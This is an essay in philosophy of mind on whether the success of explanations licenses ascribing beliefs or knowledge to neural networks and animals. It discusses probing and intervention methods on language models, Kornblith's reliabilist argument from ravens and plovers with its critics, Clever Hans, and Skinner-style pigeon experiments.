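# Whether explanatory success licenses attributing knowledge or beliefs to artificial neural networks

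## What it means to ascribe a belief because it explains

To believe something is to regard it as true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give as examples the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. People often explain what others do by citing their beliefs. They also explain animals this way and, lately, artificial neural networks, the learning systems on which chatbots run. When a bird hides food and flies back to the right spot days later, an observer says that it knows where the food is. When a chatbot answers "Paris" to a question about which city the Eiffel Tower stands in, the user says that it knows. Each speaker is ascribing a mental state, which means claiming that a particular system has it. Neither has seen the state. They ascribe it because it would explain what the bird or the chatbot did, and philosophers disagree about how good a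 reason that is.

Most sides can accept a working definition on which a belief represents the world as being some way and guides what the believer does. Knowledge also requires that the belief be true and not just a lucky guess. Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. One of them, Hilary Kornblith, built a theory of knowledge on the way scientists explain animal behaviour. The theories that figure most in the dispute over neural networks do not mention conscious experience in their definitions, though some philosophers do tie belief to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), for example, includes an account on which to believe is to be disposed to feel conviction.

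Whether an AI system really has beliefs matters in practice. A liar says what he believes to be false, so a model without beliefs could mislead people but could not lie to them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but that the evidence on whether they act from beliefs and desires is inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. That may show that the model has no settled belief or, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, that what it believes differs from what it tells the user. Someone deciding whether to trust the model would want to know which. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses a different safety problem. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different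 from one that has a war as its goal, and a list of the concepts active inside it would not tell them apart. Beliefs and desires also matter for welfare, because on some views frustrating a being's desires harms it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many accounts of belief and desire entail that language agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, have both. That may not be enough for them to be harmed, since consciousness may also be necessary.

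### The argument and its weak points

Philosophers call the reasoning behind both ascriptions inference to the best explanation. Gilbert Harman, whose 1965 formulation appears in Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, described it as a step from the premise that one hypothesis explains the evidence better than any other would to the conclusion that it is true. Astronomy supplies a well-known success, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) recounts. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted for it, two astronomers proposed an unseen eighth planet as the best explanation, and observers soon found Neptune. With a mental state in place of the planet, the argument runs:

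1. Ascribing mental state S to a system explains its behaviour B.
2. No rival hypothesis explains B as well.
3. Whatever best explains B is probably real.
4. So the system probably has S.

Premise 1 fails if the ascription merely repeats the behaviour in other words. "It knows the city" explains nothing if it means only that the chatbot gives the right answer. The ascription starts to explain something when it has consequences beyond the case that prompted it. A bird that believes there is food at a spot should be able to head there from an unfamiliar direction, and should stop going once it finds the spot empty. A model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris should also send a tourist to a French airport. Beliefs also explain action only in combination with desires and other beliefs. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and thinks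 the umbrella will help. So explaining the bird's behaviour by a belief also requires ascribing hunger or something like it, and explaining the chatbot's answer by a belief requires ascribing some aim in answering. If the observer invents these additional states to fit the case, the ascription explains little.

Rival explanations threaten premise 2. The bird may smell the food, or it may search every place of the kind where its species hides things. The chatbot may have stored the string "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Other rival explanations are much closer to belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the possibility that language models accept claims without believing them. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, as an engineer might assume the heaviest possible load on a bridge without thinking it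 will ever occur. Belief responds to evidence and stays stable across contexts, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes. Even a hundred correct answers about Paris would fit either hypothesis if the questioner never varied the stakes.

Premise 3 has an older difficulty, which Bas van Fraassen named "the best of a bad lot". The best explanation anyone has thought of can still be false, because the true one may not have occurred to anyone. Philosophers have proposed two responses. One is to require that the best explanation also be good enough in its own right, though they still lack a criterion for "good enough". The other is to conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the alternatives considered. A successful experiment might then show that "the bird remembers the place" is closer to the truth than "the bird smells the food", and one experiment often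 can't show more than that. "It knows" also calls for care because it is a very simple explanation. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abduction, people sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations.

New information can also undermine an inference of this kind, even if all the old evidence stands. Suppose two friends who fell out badly are seen jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up. If we then learn that they are former business partners with money matters to settle, that conclusion no longer follows. For a neural network, the new information is often its training history, which a debunking explanation gives as a reason to withdraw the ascription.

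### How researchers train a network and look inside it

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. Training sets the weights. Developers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and run batches of examples through the network. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of words of text. Given "To be or not to", it should learn to assign a high probability to "be". Developers then turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked.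 They never have to write in a rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

A system's training objective alone cannot settle whether it has beliefs, so researchers have to examine the trained network. Millière and Buckner rightly reject the argument that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens, and therefore believes nothing. They call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out the later stages of training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does.

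Researchers examine a network's weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, which change with every input. Chalmers connects these to the distinction between standing beliefs and active judgements in humans. A sleeping person, for example, still has the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France. A network's counterpart to such a belief would lie in its weights, and its counterpart to an active judgement would lie in its activations.

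A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether the model keeps track of grammatical number. They feed it sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell singular from plural using those activations alone. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number. That does not show that the model uses the information. The probe may even have computed the answer itself from other information in the activations.

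Researchers therefore need to intervene, changing something inside the network to see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In a simple case described by Goldstein and Levinstein, a model should assign "apples" a higher probability than "apple" after "I ate these". If researchers edit the activations for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes the more probable word, the model was relying on what the probe had detected. Millière and Buckner set out a further test that uses the model's mistakes. Suppose the model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and the probe classifies the activations as plural. If researchers shift the activations towards singular and the model then produces the correct verb, that is some evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. Being able to misrepresent is part of what distinguishes a representation from a mere cause.

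Researchers can also intervene on a model's weights. In work that Chalmers discusses, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the layers of the language model GPT-J that mattered most to its answer "Paris" when asked about the Eiffel Tower. The last layer before the output ranked first, as expected, followed by certain activations in a middle layer. When they altered that middle layer, the model answered "Rome" instead, and it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit affected more of the model's answers than one would expect from swapping a string of words, but fewer than one would expect from changing a belief.

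### Three ways for an ascription to explain

The easiest kind of explanatory success is predicting what a system will do. Daniel Dennett calls one way of doing this the intentional stance. We credit the system with beliefs and desires, assume that it will act rationally on them, and see whether it does. The method works on people and on a good chess program, whose moves an opponent can anticipate by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. But these predictions can succeed regardless of how the system works internally.

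An ascription may also identify an internal cause, a state that carries the relevant information and produces the behaviour. Researchers use probes and interventions to look for such a state in the chatbot, and would need neuroscience to find one in the bird. This evidence rules out some rival explanations that prediction cannot, since two systems can give the same answers through different internal processes.

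We can also ask why the system acquired or kept the capacity. Birds that found their stores again presumably survived winters that others did not. Many philosophers use this kind of history to determine what a state is about. Suppose a frog has a neural state that is usually set off by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. If it is about flies because it persisted by helping frogs catch them, it is wrong when a bee sets it off. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough to confer functions in the same way, even though mutation is random and training moves weights towards lower loss. The comparison seems fair, but it leaves open what training selects for. Next-token prediction rewards probable text, so it rewards true text only when that text is also probable. Millière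 and Buckner report an argument that later training on human preferences can fill this gap because it favours factually accurate outputs.

Philosophers disagree about whether a system's history affects whether it has a belief now. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and on the usual version of that view, two systems that now work the same way have the same beliefs, whatever their histories. On this view, a network's training history is only evidence about how the network works now. Ruth Millikan, by contrast, holds that states with identical causal roles can differ in function because their histories differ.

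Even all three successes together may not be enough for belief. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and steer them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets cause the swimming, the benefit explains why the bacteria have magnets, and an observer can predict which way they will go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief, Fred Dretske was willing to say that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, but he denied that the bacteria have full beliefs because they lack associative learning and an integrated set of such systems. We should therefore attribute no richer a state than the explanation requires, and sometimes the evidence supports attributing only a representation.

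### Useful or true

An ascription can be useful without being true. Realists about belief think there is a fact about whether a bird or a chatbot has a particular belief. Instrumentalists think that talk of belief is a tool. Hard instrumentalists think there are no beliefs, only a handy way of speaking. Soft instrumentalists compare beliefs to the equator, which isn't a physical line, though we still say something true about a country's position when we say it lies on the equator.

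Realists and instrumentalists can agree on every experimental result and still interpret it differently. When ascribing a belief predicts behaviour well, the realist attributes the success to the belief, and the instrumentalist attributes it to a pattern in the behaviour that the word "belief" summarises. If an internal state passes probing and intervention tests, the realist may say that researchers have found the belief. The instrumentalist will accept the mechanism but regard "belief" as a label that a more mature science might drop. They also explain learning differently. The realist thinks the bird kept its habit because its beliefs about food were mostly true, while the instrumentalist thinks the history of rewarded searches fully explains the habit and "it learned where the food was" is shorthand for that history.

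The size of the step in premise 3 depends on what belief is. According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an internal state with that content that plays the right causal role, so a representationalist who has seen only behaviour must infer the hidden state and could easily be wrong. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has the beliefs that best make sense of its behaviour as rational. On this view, providing the best explanation is almost all it takes for a belief to be real, and Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would therefore have beliefs. Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern in what the system does and would do, including, on broader versions, what it would feel. They don't require any particular inner state, but they need to know how the system would behave in untested circumstances.

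The choice of theory also affects where researchers should look. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for representationalists, because researchers can fully inspect the inside of a network, while the behavioural evidence is thinner than it is for humans. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect internal access may be neither necessary nor sufficient, and that behaviour across many different settings is what distinguishes mental states. They have the better case on telling belief from acceptance, since that difference shows only when contexts and stakes change. An intervention can still reveal whether the same internal state produces the behaviour in each context.

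In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems people chat with as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A quasi-belief is what an interpretationist would call a belief. Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers stipulates this definition and does not offer it as a theory of what belief really is. These terms let researchers describe a chatbot and predict its behavior without first settling whether it has a mind. Practical questions remain, because someone still has to show that saying what one quasi-believes to be false amounts to lying, or that frustrating a quasi-desire is a harm.

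## Kornblith's argument from ravens and plovers

Hilary Kornblith is a realist about both belief and knowledge. In *Knowledge and its Place in Nature* (2002), he argues that philosophers should study knowledge itself, not our concept of it. When Richard Marshall asked him to defend this in the interview *on reflection*, Kornblith pointed to early chemists who wanted to find out what acids are. They knew their understanding of acids was primitive, so analysing their concept would have taught them little. Kornblith thinks the word "knowledge" must earn its place as "acid" did, by belonging to a successful empirical theory. The things we call knowledge must also have something in common that the theory can use, unlike a collection of ships, shoes and sealing wax.

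He finds such a theory in cognitive ethology, the study of animals' mental lives, particularly in their natural surroundings. Two of his examples are birds that seem to deceive other animals. Hanson's *The Epistemological Significance of Reflective Access* (2010) retells a report by the biologist Bernd Heinrich about ravens that work in pairs to rob an osprey. One raven distracts the osprey on its nest while the other steals its eggs. Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* draws on research by Carolyn Ristau to describe the second example, piping plovers, which are small shorebirds that nest on the ground. When a predator approaches the nest on foot, the plover pretends to have a broken wing, which makes it look like easy prey. The predator follows it, and the plover flies off once they are far enough from the nest.

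"Distract" and "pretend" already credit the birds with aims. Kornblith's argument begins with the question of whether scientists could do without such words.

### From movement to belief

Kornblith claims that nobody can say what the birds are doing without talking the way ethologists do. The fact that ethologists talk this way proves little by itself, since people say that a printer doesn't want to print without concluding that it has desires. Kornblith's claim rests on how behaviour is classified. An animal moving its legs fast may be running from a predator, chasing a mate or playing, and an escaping animal may run or walk. Sorting behaviour by limb movements alone would therefore group some escapes with play and separate them from other escapes. Similarly, a raven might hop along the rim of the nest one day and dive at the osprey the next, and both would count as distracting the osprey.

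Sorting behaviour by its aim does not yet require belief. Plants bend towards light in many different ways, and they have no beliefs about where it is. Kornblith next argues that animals can meet their biological needs only by registering features of their surroundings, such as where the food is and whether something is guarding it. He thinks chemistry can explain everything a plant does in response to its surroundings, but that a chemical explanation of the raven's behaviour would miss what the relevant internal states have in common. States that carry the information "the osprey is on the nest" may differ physically from one animal to the next but share that information. They combine with the raven's needs to produce its behaviour, much as beliefs combine with desires. On this account, the raven wants an egg, believes that the osprey is in the way, and acts accordingly.

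Kornblith adds that no one has explained behaviour this complex without appealing to representations. This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it is open to van Fraassen's worry that the right explanation may not have occurred to anyone. It also supports less than Kornblith concludes, because even if every good explanation of the theft involves representations, some representations may not be beliefs.

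He accepts that particular ascriptions can turn out to be wrong, and he discusses an example. Young chimpanzees in experiments by Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy asked for food from a researcher who faced them but not from one who was looking away. They also followed a researcher's gaze, so they seemed to understand that people can see. But further tests found that they treated a researcher with a bucket over her head just like one who held the bucket beside her head. The chimpanzees apparently did not know who could see them. Kornblith argues that this result undermines only one mental ascription. Nothing in it suggests that the chimpanzees did not want the food, or did not believe that a person might hand it over. He also thinks that scientists have worried far more about ascribing too much to animals, which a rule known as Morgan's canon warns against, than about ascribing too little.

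### From belief to knowledge

Kornblith thinks that we don't need to appeal to knowledge to explain what a single bird does on a single occasion. A plover drags its wing because it believes that a predator is near and wants to protect its eggs. It would do the same if the belief were false, for example if it mistook a harmless walker for a hunter. As Kornblith told Marshall, an animal that believes something behaves no differently from one that knows it.

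Kornblith appeals to knowledge to explain why plovers in general can detect predators. Presumably, plovers that noticed foxes in time raised more chicks. A lucky true belief could save one nest, but the ability could spread and last only if the birds' way of forming beliefs about predators was right again and again. Kornblith concludes that the explanation requires reliably produced true beliefs. He says ethologists call these beliefs knowledge, and he thinks this is what knowledge is.

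"It believes that a fox is near" therefore explains why this plover is dragging its wing, while "Plovers can know when a predator is near" explains why there are plovers that do this and why they do well on beaches with foxes. Saying that this plover knows adds that its belief is true and that an ability suited to the beach produced it, but this does not help predict what the bird will do in the next minute. So even if ascribing a belief predicts an individual's behaviour perfectly, that success is no reason to say that the individual knows.

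The two levels of explanation are easy to confuse. Bishop (2024), in *Hilary Kornblith's Scientific Epistemology*, a sympathetic review of Kornblith's 2022 book, illustrates the theory with children and a dog who come running when the dinner bell rings. Bishop writes that they come because they know that the bell means dinner. But on Kornblith's account, the belief that it means dinner would bring them just as fast, even if someone had rung the bell as a joke. Knowledge would instead explain why children and dogs can learn what bells mean.

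Kornblith also holds that knowledge is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whatever people think about it. He follows the philosopher Richard Boyd, who takes a natural kind to be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying cause. Tigers usually have stripes, four legs and sharp teeth, though a tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger. Their genes and the demands of their habitat keep these properties together, so someone who has studied a few tigers can say a good deal about the next one. Kornblith thinks knowledge is a cluster of this sort. A reliable process produces true beliefs, the beliefs help the animal get what it needs, and natural selection therefore preserves the process. He calls knowledge an "ecological kind" because it depends on how well an animal fits its environment. An ability that gives a plover knowledge on its own beach might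 produce mostly errors somewhere else.

Hanson doubts that Kornblith found the two levels in the science he cites. He credits the idea partly to work on dolphins by Louis Herman and Palmer Morrel-Samuels. She points out that in their article they write about what an individual adult dolphin must know and never mention belief. She also asks why we could not say that dolphins succeed because they consistently form true beliefs. Kornblith can easily reply that, on his theory, this is just another way of saying that dolphins have knowledge. Her point about the article is more damaging, because if ethologists do not themselves reserve "knowledge" for explanations of a species, the division is Kornblith's own proposal about what their explanations need, and he cannot defend it by deferring to them.

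### What "knowledge" adds to the explanation

The philosopher Paul Roth agrees with Kornblith that philosophy should be continuous with science, but he thinks the argument about animals fails. In his review of Kornblith's book, also titled *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, Roth asks what attributing knowledge or beliefs to the ravens would help anyone predict. He says that ravens near eggs will do what they can to take them. Someone who had noticed this would expect the theft without any theory of the ravens' minds.

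Roth is right that a report of one clever theft does not show that "belief" has any predictive value. But his own rule is partly psychological. "They will do what they can to take them" covers any number of different movements and groups them by what the ravens are after, which is the first step of Kornblith's argument. The rule leaves out belief, which does lead to further predictions. If the ravens distract the osprey because they believe it is guarding the eggs, they should not bother when they can see that it has gone, or when they have watched another animal empty the nest. A habit of harassing ospreys near nests would not lead us to expect either exception. To answer Roth, researchers would need to vary the circumstances in this way.

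Kornblith's own answer is more general. He told Marshall that he largely defers to cognitive ethologists on whether animals have beliefs and knowledge. He said their theories have a fine record of prediction and explanation, while philosophers who object to successful sciences from the armchair have a bad record. This does not quite answer the objection, because a science can have a good record even if some of its terms contributed nothing to it, and Roth is asking what "belief" and "knowledge" contributed to the ethologists' theories.

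Roth also objects that Kornblith introduces truth by definition. The plovers succeed, so they must have abilities suited to their surroundings, and Kornblith calls what these abilities produce knowledge. He defines knowledge as reliably produced true belief, and reliability as producing more truths than falsehoods. Roth argues that nobody has discovered that the plovers' beliefs are mostly true.

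The definition is unobjectionable, but whether a given species has a process that fits it is a factual question. Roth has found a real gap in the argument, because an animal can succeed without being right most of the time. Suppose a hundred figures approach a nest over a summer and five of them are predators. A plover that takes them all for predators is wrong ninety-five times but never loses an egg by ignoring a fox. Another plover is wrong only once, when it ignores a fox, and loses its whole brood. If false alarms do little harm, selection will favour the bird whose beliefs are mostly false. Real plovers are probably somewhere in between. According to Starzak and Newen, they treat people as potential predators but can learn that a particular person who has come close without ever attacking is not dangerous. This is some evidence that their judgements become more accurate with experience,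 and it comes from observing their behaviour rather than from the fact that they have survived.

Kornblith seems to have accepted much of this later. When Marshall raised the doubt, which he attributed to the philosopher Stephen Stich, Kornblith agreed that nobody can quickly infer that a mental mechanism is reliable from the fact that it evolved. He said experimental psychologists have to find out whether a particular mechanism is reliable, and that its evolutionary origin is "of no use at all" in deciding. This is a good reply to the charge that truth enters by definition, because experiments can show whether a process produces truths. But it also seems to make the success of a species much weaker evidence that its members have knowledge, and the original argument relied on that evidence.

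A related problem is how reliable a process has to be to produce knowledge. In his 2022 book, Kornblith suggests that it must be reliable enough for the species to survive in its environment. Bishop replies that in any species that has existed for a long time, every process has been that reliable, so every true belief its members have would count as knowledge, which can't be right. He is not sure that the problem has a solution. The plover with ninety-five false alarms makes it worse. Its species might survive very well, but few people would say that the plover knows a predator is near the five times it happens to be right.

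Roth also denies that knowledge could be a natural kind. Samples of water share a molecular structure, and chemists can say how this structure produces water's other properties. Reliable eyes, ears and memories, by contrast, work in quite different ways, and we learn that they are reliable only by seeing how they perform. Kornblith has the stronger position here, because he never claimed that knowledge has a single physical basis, and Boyd's account allows a thing's surroundings, as well as its insides, to hold a cluster of properties together. Biologists also make good use of categories such as "predator", whose members have no common structure. But Kornblith still needs evidence that truth, reliability and success occur together across species, and the false alarms show how one could occur without the others.

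Kornblith also says little about what makes an animal's belief true. Roth notes that an account of truth for sentences would not cover the representations of a creature without language. When Marshall asked about truth, Kornblith said that he was drawn to the view that truth is correspondence with the facts but had nothing original to add. That may be enough for a plover. We don't need a theory of truth to check whether there was a fox, as long as we are entitled to say that the bird's state was about foxes.

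### Animal knowledge and human knowledge

Kornblith makes the further claim that people have the same kind of knowledge he attributes to plovers. He holds that philosophers have been discussing the knowledge ethologists now study all along, and that people can know things without being able to give reasons for them or reflect on how they came to believe them.

Bermúdez (2006), in *Knowledge, Naturalism, and Cognitive Ethology*, is willing to grant that knowledge does not require reflection. But he questions whether taking reflection away from human knowledge leaves what animals have, because people use logic even when they are not reflecting. For example, someone who thinks her keys are in her coat or in her bag may find the coat pocket empty and reach for the bag. Bermúdez argues that to understand "or", she has to grasp that the thoughts on either side of it cannot both be false, which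 means thinking about how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another. He also argues that we can hold a thought in mind in this way only through a sentence that expresses it. On this view, a creature without language could not think that the keys are in the coat or the bag. Nor could it infer "something is hungry" from "this dog is hungry", because that requires taking a thought apart and replacing one of its components. If he is right, much of what people know without reflection depends on reasoning that plovers cannot do.

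Much depends on whether using "or" requires thinking about thoughts. An animal that finds one of two hiding places empty and goes straight to the other seems to have reasoned as the woman did about her keys. Bermúdez accepts that animals reason, but he thinks their reasoning can be explained without crediting them with logical concepts. In *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, Stephens (2016) reports that Martin Kusch made a similar objection in 2005, and considers the dispute unsettled.

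Kornblith's later work deals mostly with reflection. In *On Reflection* (2012) he argues that philosophers have treated it almost as a mystical power, when it is subject to the same kinds of limits as the rest of our thinking. In his 2022 book, as Bishop summarises it, he goes further and argues that people who examine their own reasoning have little access to how they reached a conclusion and sometimes make up a story about it. He thinks reflection helps mainly when people have to defend their views to others, which is how it contributes to science. This counts against the view that human knowledge is special because it is reflective, but it does not answer Bermúdez, who is talking about inferences that people make without reflecting.

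Kornblith gives a better reply in his first chapter, where he says that an inference is legitimate if it is reliable. By that standard, logic is one more way of arriving at true beliefs. A bat finds a moth by its echo and an owl finds a mouse by listening for it, but we don't say that they have two kinds of knowledge. If a belief counts as knowledge because a reliable process produced it, then the woman who infers where her keys are and the plover that spots a fox both have knowledge, even if only the woman can use "or". This reply is consistent, but it makes knowledge a very broad kind. We can learn a good deal about the next tiger by studying a few others, but very little about how people work out where their keys are by studying how plovers detect foxes.

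Even someone who accepts one broad kind may ask why ethologists should define it. Bermúdez points out that Kornblith describes animals as processing information, whereas Ristau, who studied the plovers, defines cognitive ethology as the study of animals' mental experiences, which may include conscious ones. A philosopher who started from neuroscience might decide that a mature science has no use for "belief" or "knowledge". Kusch proposed sociology as an alternative, since sociologists of science treat knowledge as social. Kornblith replied in 2005 that ethology's account is better than the sociologists'. Stephens objects that this gives no reason to exclude every other science.

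Stephens's example is cognitive neuroscience, where "knowledge" often means what a person has stored in long-term memory. The neuroscientists he quotes count opinions and beliefs as knowledge, along with facts and the meanings of words. Much of what they call knowledge may therefore be false, because human memory and judgement are prone to systematic errors. For this reason, Stephens would keep the idea that knowledge is a natural kind but drop the claim that ethology provides the only acceptable account of it. Ethologists ask why an animal has an ability, while neuroscientists ask how the ability works. He suggests that memory may be the underlying structure of what Kornblith calls knowledge.

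That suggestion is useful, but the difference in vocabulary does not show that the two sciences have rival theories of one thing. If someone firmly misremembers Sydney as the capital of Australia, a neuroscientist may classify the stored memory as semantic knowledge, but few philosophers would say that she knows Sydney is the capital. Kornblith can reply that he is interested in whatever explains successful behaviour, and that neuroscientists are using the same word for something else. He must then rely on the explanation itself instead of on how scientists talk, as he already must after Hanson's point about the dolphins.

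### A stricter test for belief

The argument assumes that the birds have beliefs. Starzak and Newen are realists who think that many animals do, but they deny that a single piece of behaviour, however clever it looks, can establish this. Some ants, for example, carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to the smell of oleic acid. Once we know that an ant has detected the acid, we know more or less what it will do. A single belief does not determine behaviour in this way, because what a believer does also depends on its other beliefs and its desires.

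Starzak and Newen therefore require that the animal's information not be tied to one response. The animal must be able to combine it with other information and use it for different purposes, including in ways the animal hasn't used it before. The information must also have some structure, so that the animal can represent one object as having several properties, or several objects as sharing a property. And the animal must revise the information when it learns something new. All of these come in degrees, so an animal's states can be more or less like beliefs. To find out how much, researchers have to look at a whole pattern of behaviour and how it develops.

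The plovers do badly on this test. They can learn which people are harmless, but this only changes what sets off the display. Once a plover with a nest nearby has identified an approaching animal as a predator, its only response is the broken-wing act. Starzak and Newen conclude that the plover's state is what Ruth Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes how things are and directs the animal's response. It is as if the bird had a single signal meaning both "predator here" and "drag your wing". They think that saying the plover represents a predator still explains something, but that the state is not much like a belief.

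Researchers have trained rats in a maze with eight arms, where finding ordinary food in one arm in the morning means there will be chocolate in another at midday. The rats learn this, which requires keeping track of the type of food, the place and the time of day. They can also learn new combinations when the rules change, or treat the maze as two separate systems of three arms each and ignore the remaining two. A fixed routine of turning left and then right would not adapt so easily. Starzak and Newen think this flexibility justifies saying that a rat believes there will be chocolate in the seventh arm at midday.

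They also consider it useful to ascribe beliefs to corvids, the family that includes ravens. That makes the raven a better example for Kornblith than the plover, though the egg theft alone would not pass their test. We would want to know whether a raven that has learned where an osprey nests can use this for other purposes, such as avoiding the nest when it has food of its own to protect.

The plover is a bigger problem for Kornblith than the loss of one example. If knowledge is a kind of true belief, a bird without beliefs about predators cannot know that one is near, however good it is at detecting them. Yet his explanation of why plovers have this ability works just as well without belief. The birds raised more chicks because they had a state that reliably occurred when a predator was near and made them drag a wing. So explaining a species' success may require only accurate representation.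 Kornblith could answer that knowledge also comes in degrees, and that plovers have a little of it. Otherwise he needs evidence of belief beyond the species' success before he can attribute knowledge to it.

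## A trained horse, trained pigeons and what their learning history shows

Kornblith's case for animal knowledge draws on the history of a species. Psychologists have often treated an individual animal's history, meaning what it has learned and how, as a reason to withdraw a claim about its mind, and their standard cautionary example is a trained horse.

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, was showing crowds a horse called Hans who seemed to read, do sums, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Von Osten had taught him much as one would teach a child, using a frame of movable balls for counting. Hans could also answer other people's questions correctly, which made a deliberate trick seem unlikely.

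### Clever Hans

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes asking the horse each kind of question under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner had seen it, but in 8% of 49 when nobody had. He did no better for his master, von Osten, than for anyone else. He tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten had not looked at, and 8 once von Osten had looked. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated the sums knowing the totals, he got 29 right.

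So Hans needed something from the questioner. Von Osten thought the horse's hearing was sharp enough to pick up questions people only said to themselves. As evidence, he had tests in which Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when sound was blocked, for example with ear-muffs, and all 28 right when sound could get through. But Pfungst repeated these tests and found that Hans sometimes answered correctly when he supposedly could not hear, and did just as well when Pfungst had not thought the question. Blocking Hans's view with large blinders did reduce his accuracy, from 89% when he could see the questioner to 6% when he certainly could not.

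Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking Hans a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch his foot, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They made both movements without realizing it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Hans also started tapping without being asked a question if Pfungst stooped to write a note.

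The cue also explained behaviour that seemed to show subtler mental states. Hans sometimes began an extra tap and drew his foot back before it reached the ground, as if he had noticed a mistake. At other times he finished with an emphatic tap of the left foot, as if sure of the answer. Pfungst found that the first happened because the questioner's head jerk came slightly late, and the second because the questioner had not fully straightened up. Because the cue explained the errors and hesitations as well as the right answers, it was a much better explanation than one that covered only the successes.

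Pfungst refuted the claim that Hans could do arithmetic by showing what the tapping depended on at the time, and he did not need to know how Hans had learned the cue. Anyone going by the record of the lessons would have concluded that Hans could count, since von Osten had spent years teaching him to. But such a record shows only what the teacher taught, and the pupil may have learned something else. The result also left open whether Hans had beliefs. He detected movements that most observers missed, at distances of up to three and a half metres, and he may well have believed that stopping at the right moment would get him a carrot.

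### Morgan's canon

Psychologists often cite Hans in support of the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's canon of 1894, which says that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it too. Watching heads is lower than adding numbers, so under the canon we should prefer the explanation that Hans watched heads. But Pfungst didn't need the canon, because a horse that could add would have got the whispered sums right. The canon matters only when the evidence fits both explanations. It also couldn't have helped anyone choose between von Osten's theory about hearing and Pfungst's about sight, since neither sense is higher than the other.

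A serious objection to the canon is that nobody has shown that the lower explanation is more likely to be true when the evidence fits both. In *On Pigeons and People*, the behaviourist Robert Epstein (1981) points out in a different context that evolution does not select for parsimony, and that our bodies are full of redundant organs and mechanisms. The lower explanation may also be more complicated. Explaining fifty responses by fifty separate habits requires only low faculties, but a single belief might explain them all. The canon also guards only against ascribing too much, which Kornblith thinks is the error scientists already worry about most. When the evidence supports both explanations equally, it seems better to suspend judgement and look for a test for which they predict different results.

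### Pigeons trained in parts

Unlike Pfungst, who had to discover the rival explanation, Epstein, Robert Lanza and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner built theirs in advance. They picked feats that other researchers had explained by mental states in chimpanzees, trained pigeons in what they took to be the component skills, and waited to see whether the feats would appear.

Epstein, Lanza and Skinner began with communication, after a 1978 report that two chimpanzees had exchanged information using symbols. In *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)* (1980), they trained two birds, Jack and Jill, separately for five weeks. Jill earned grain by pecking the letter (R, G or Y) that matched a coloured light, and Jack earned it by pecking the colour that matched a letter. They then moved Jill's lights back into a recess and gradually covered it with a curtain, until she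 had to push her head through to see the colour. Jack learned to peck a key marked WHAT COLOR? to get a letter, then a key marked THANK YOU, which fed Jill, and then the matching colour.

The first time they worked side by side, the birds got more than half the trials right, compared with the 11% expected by chance. After five days of living together, they got more than 90% right. When the researchers covered Jill's letter keys, Jack's accuracy fell to 30%, about what he would get by guessing among three colours.

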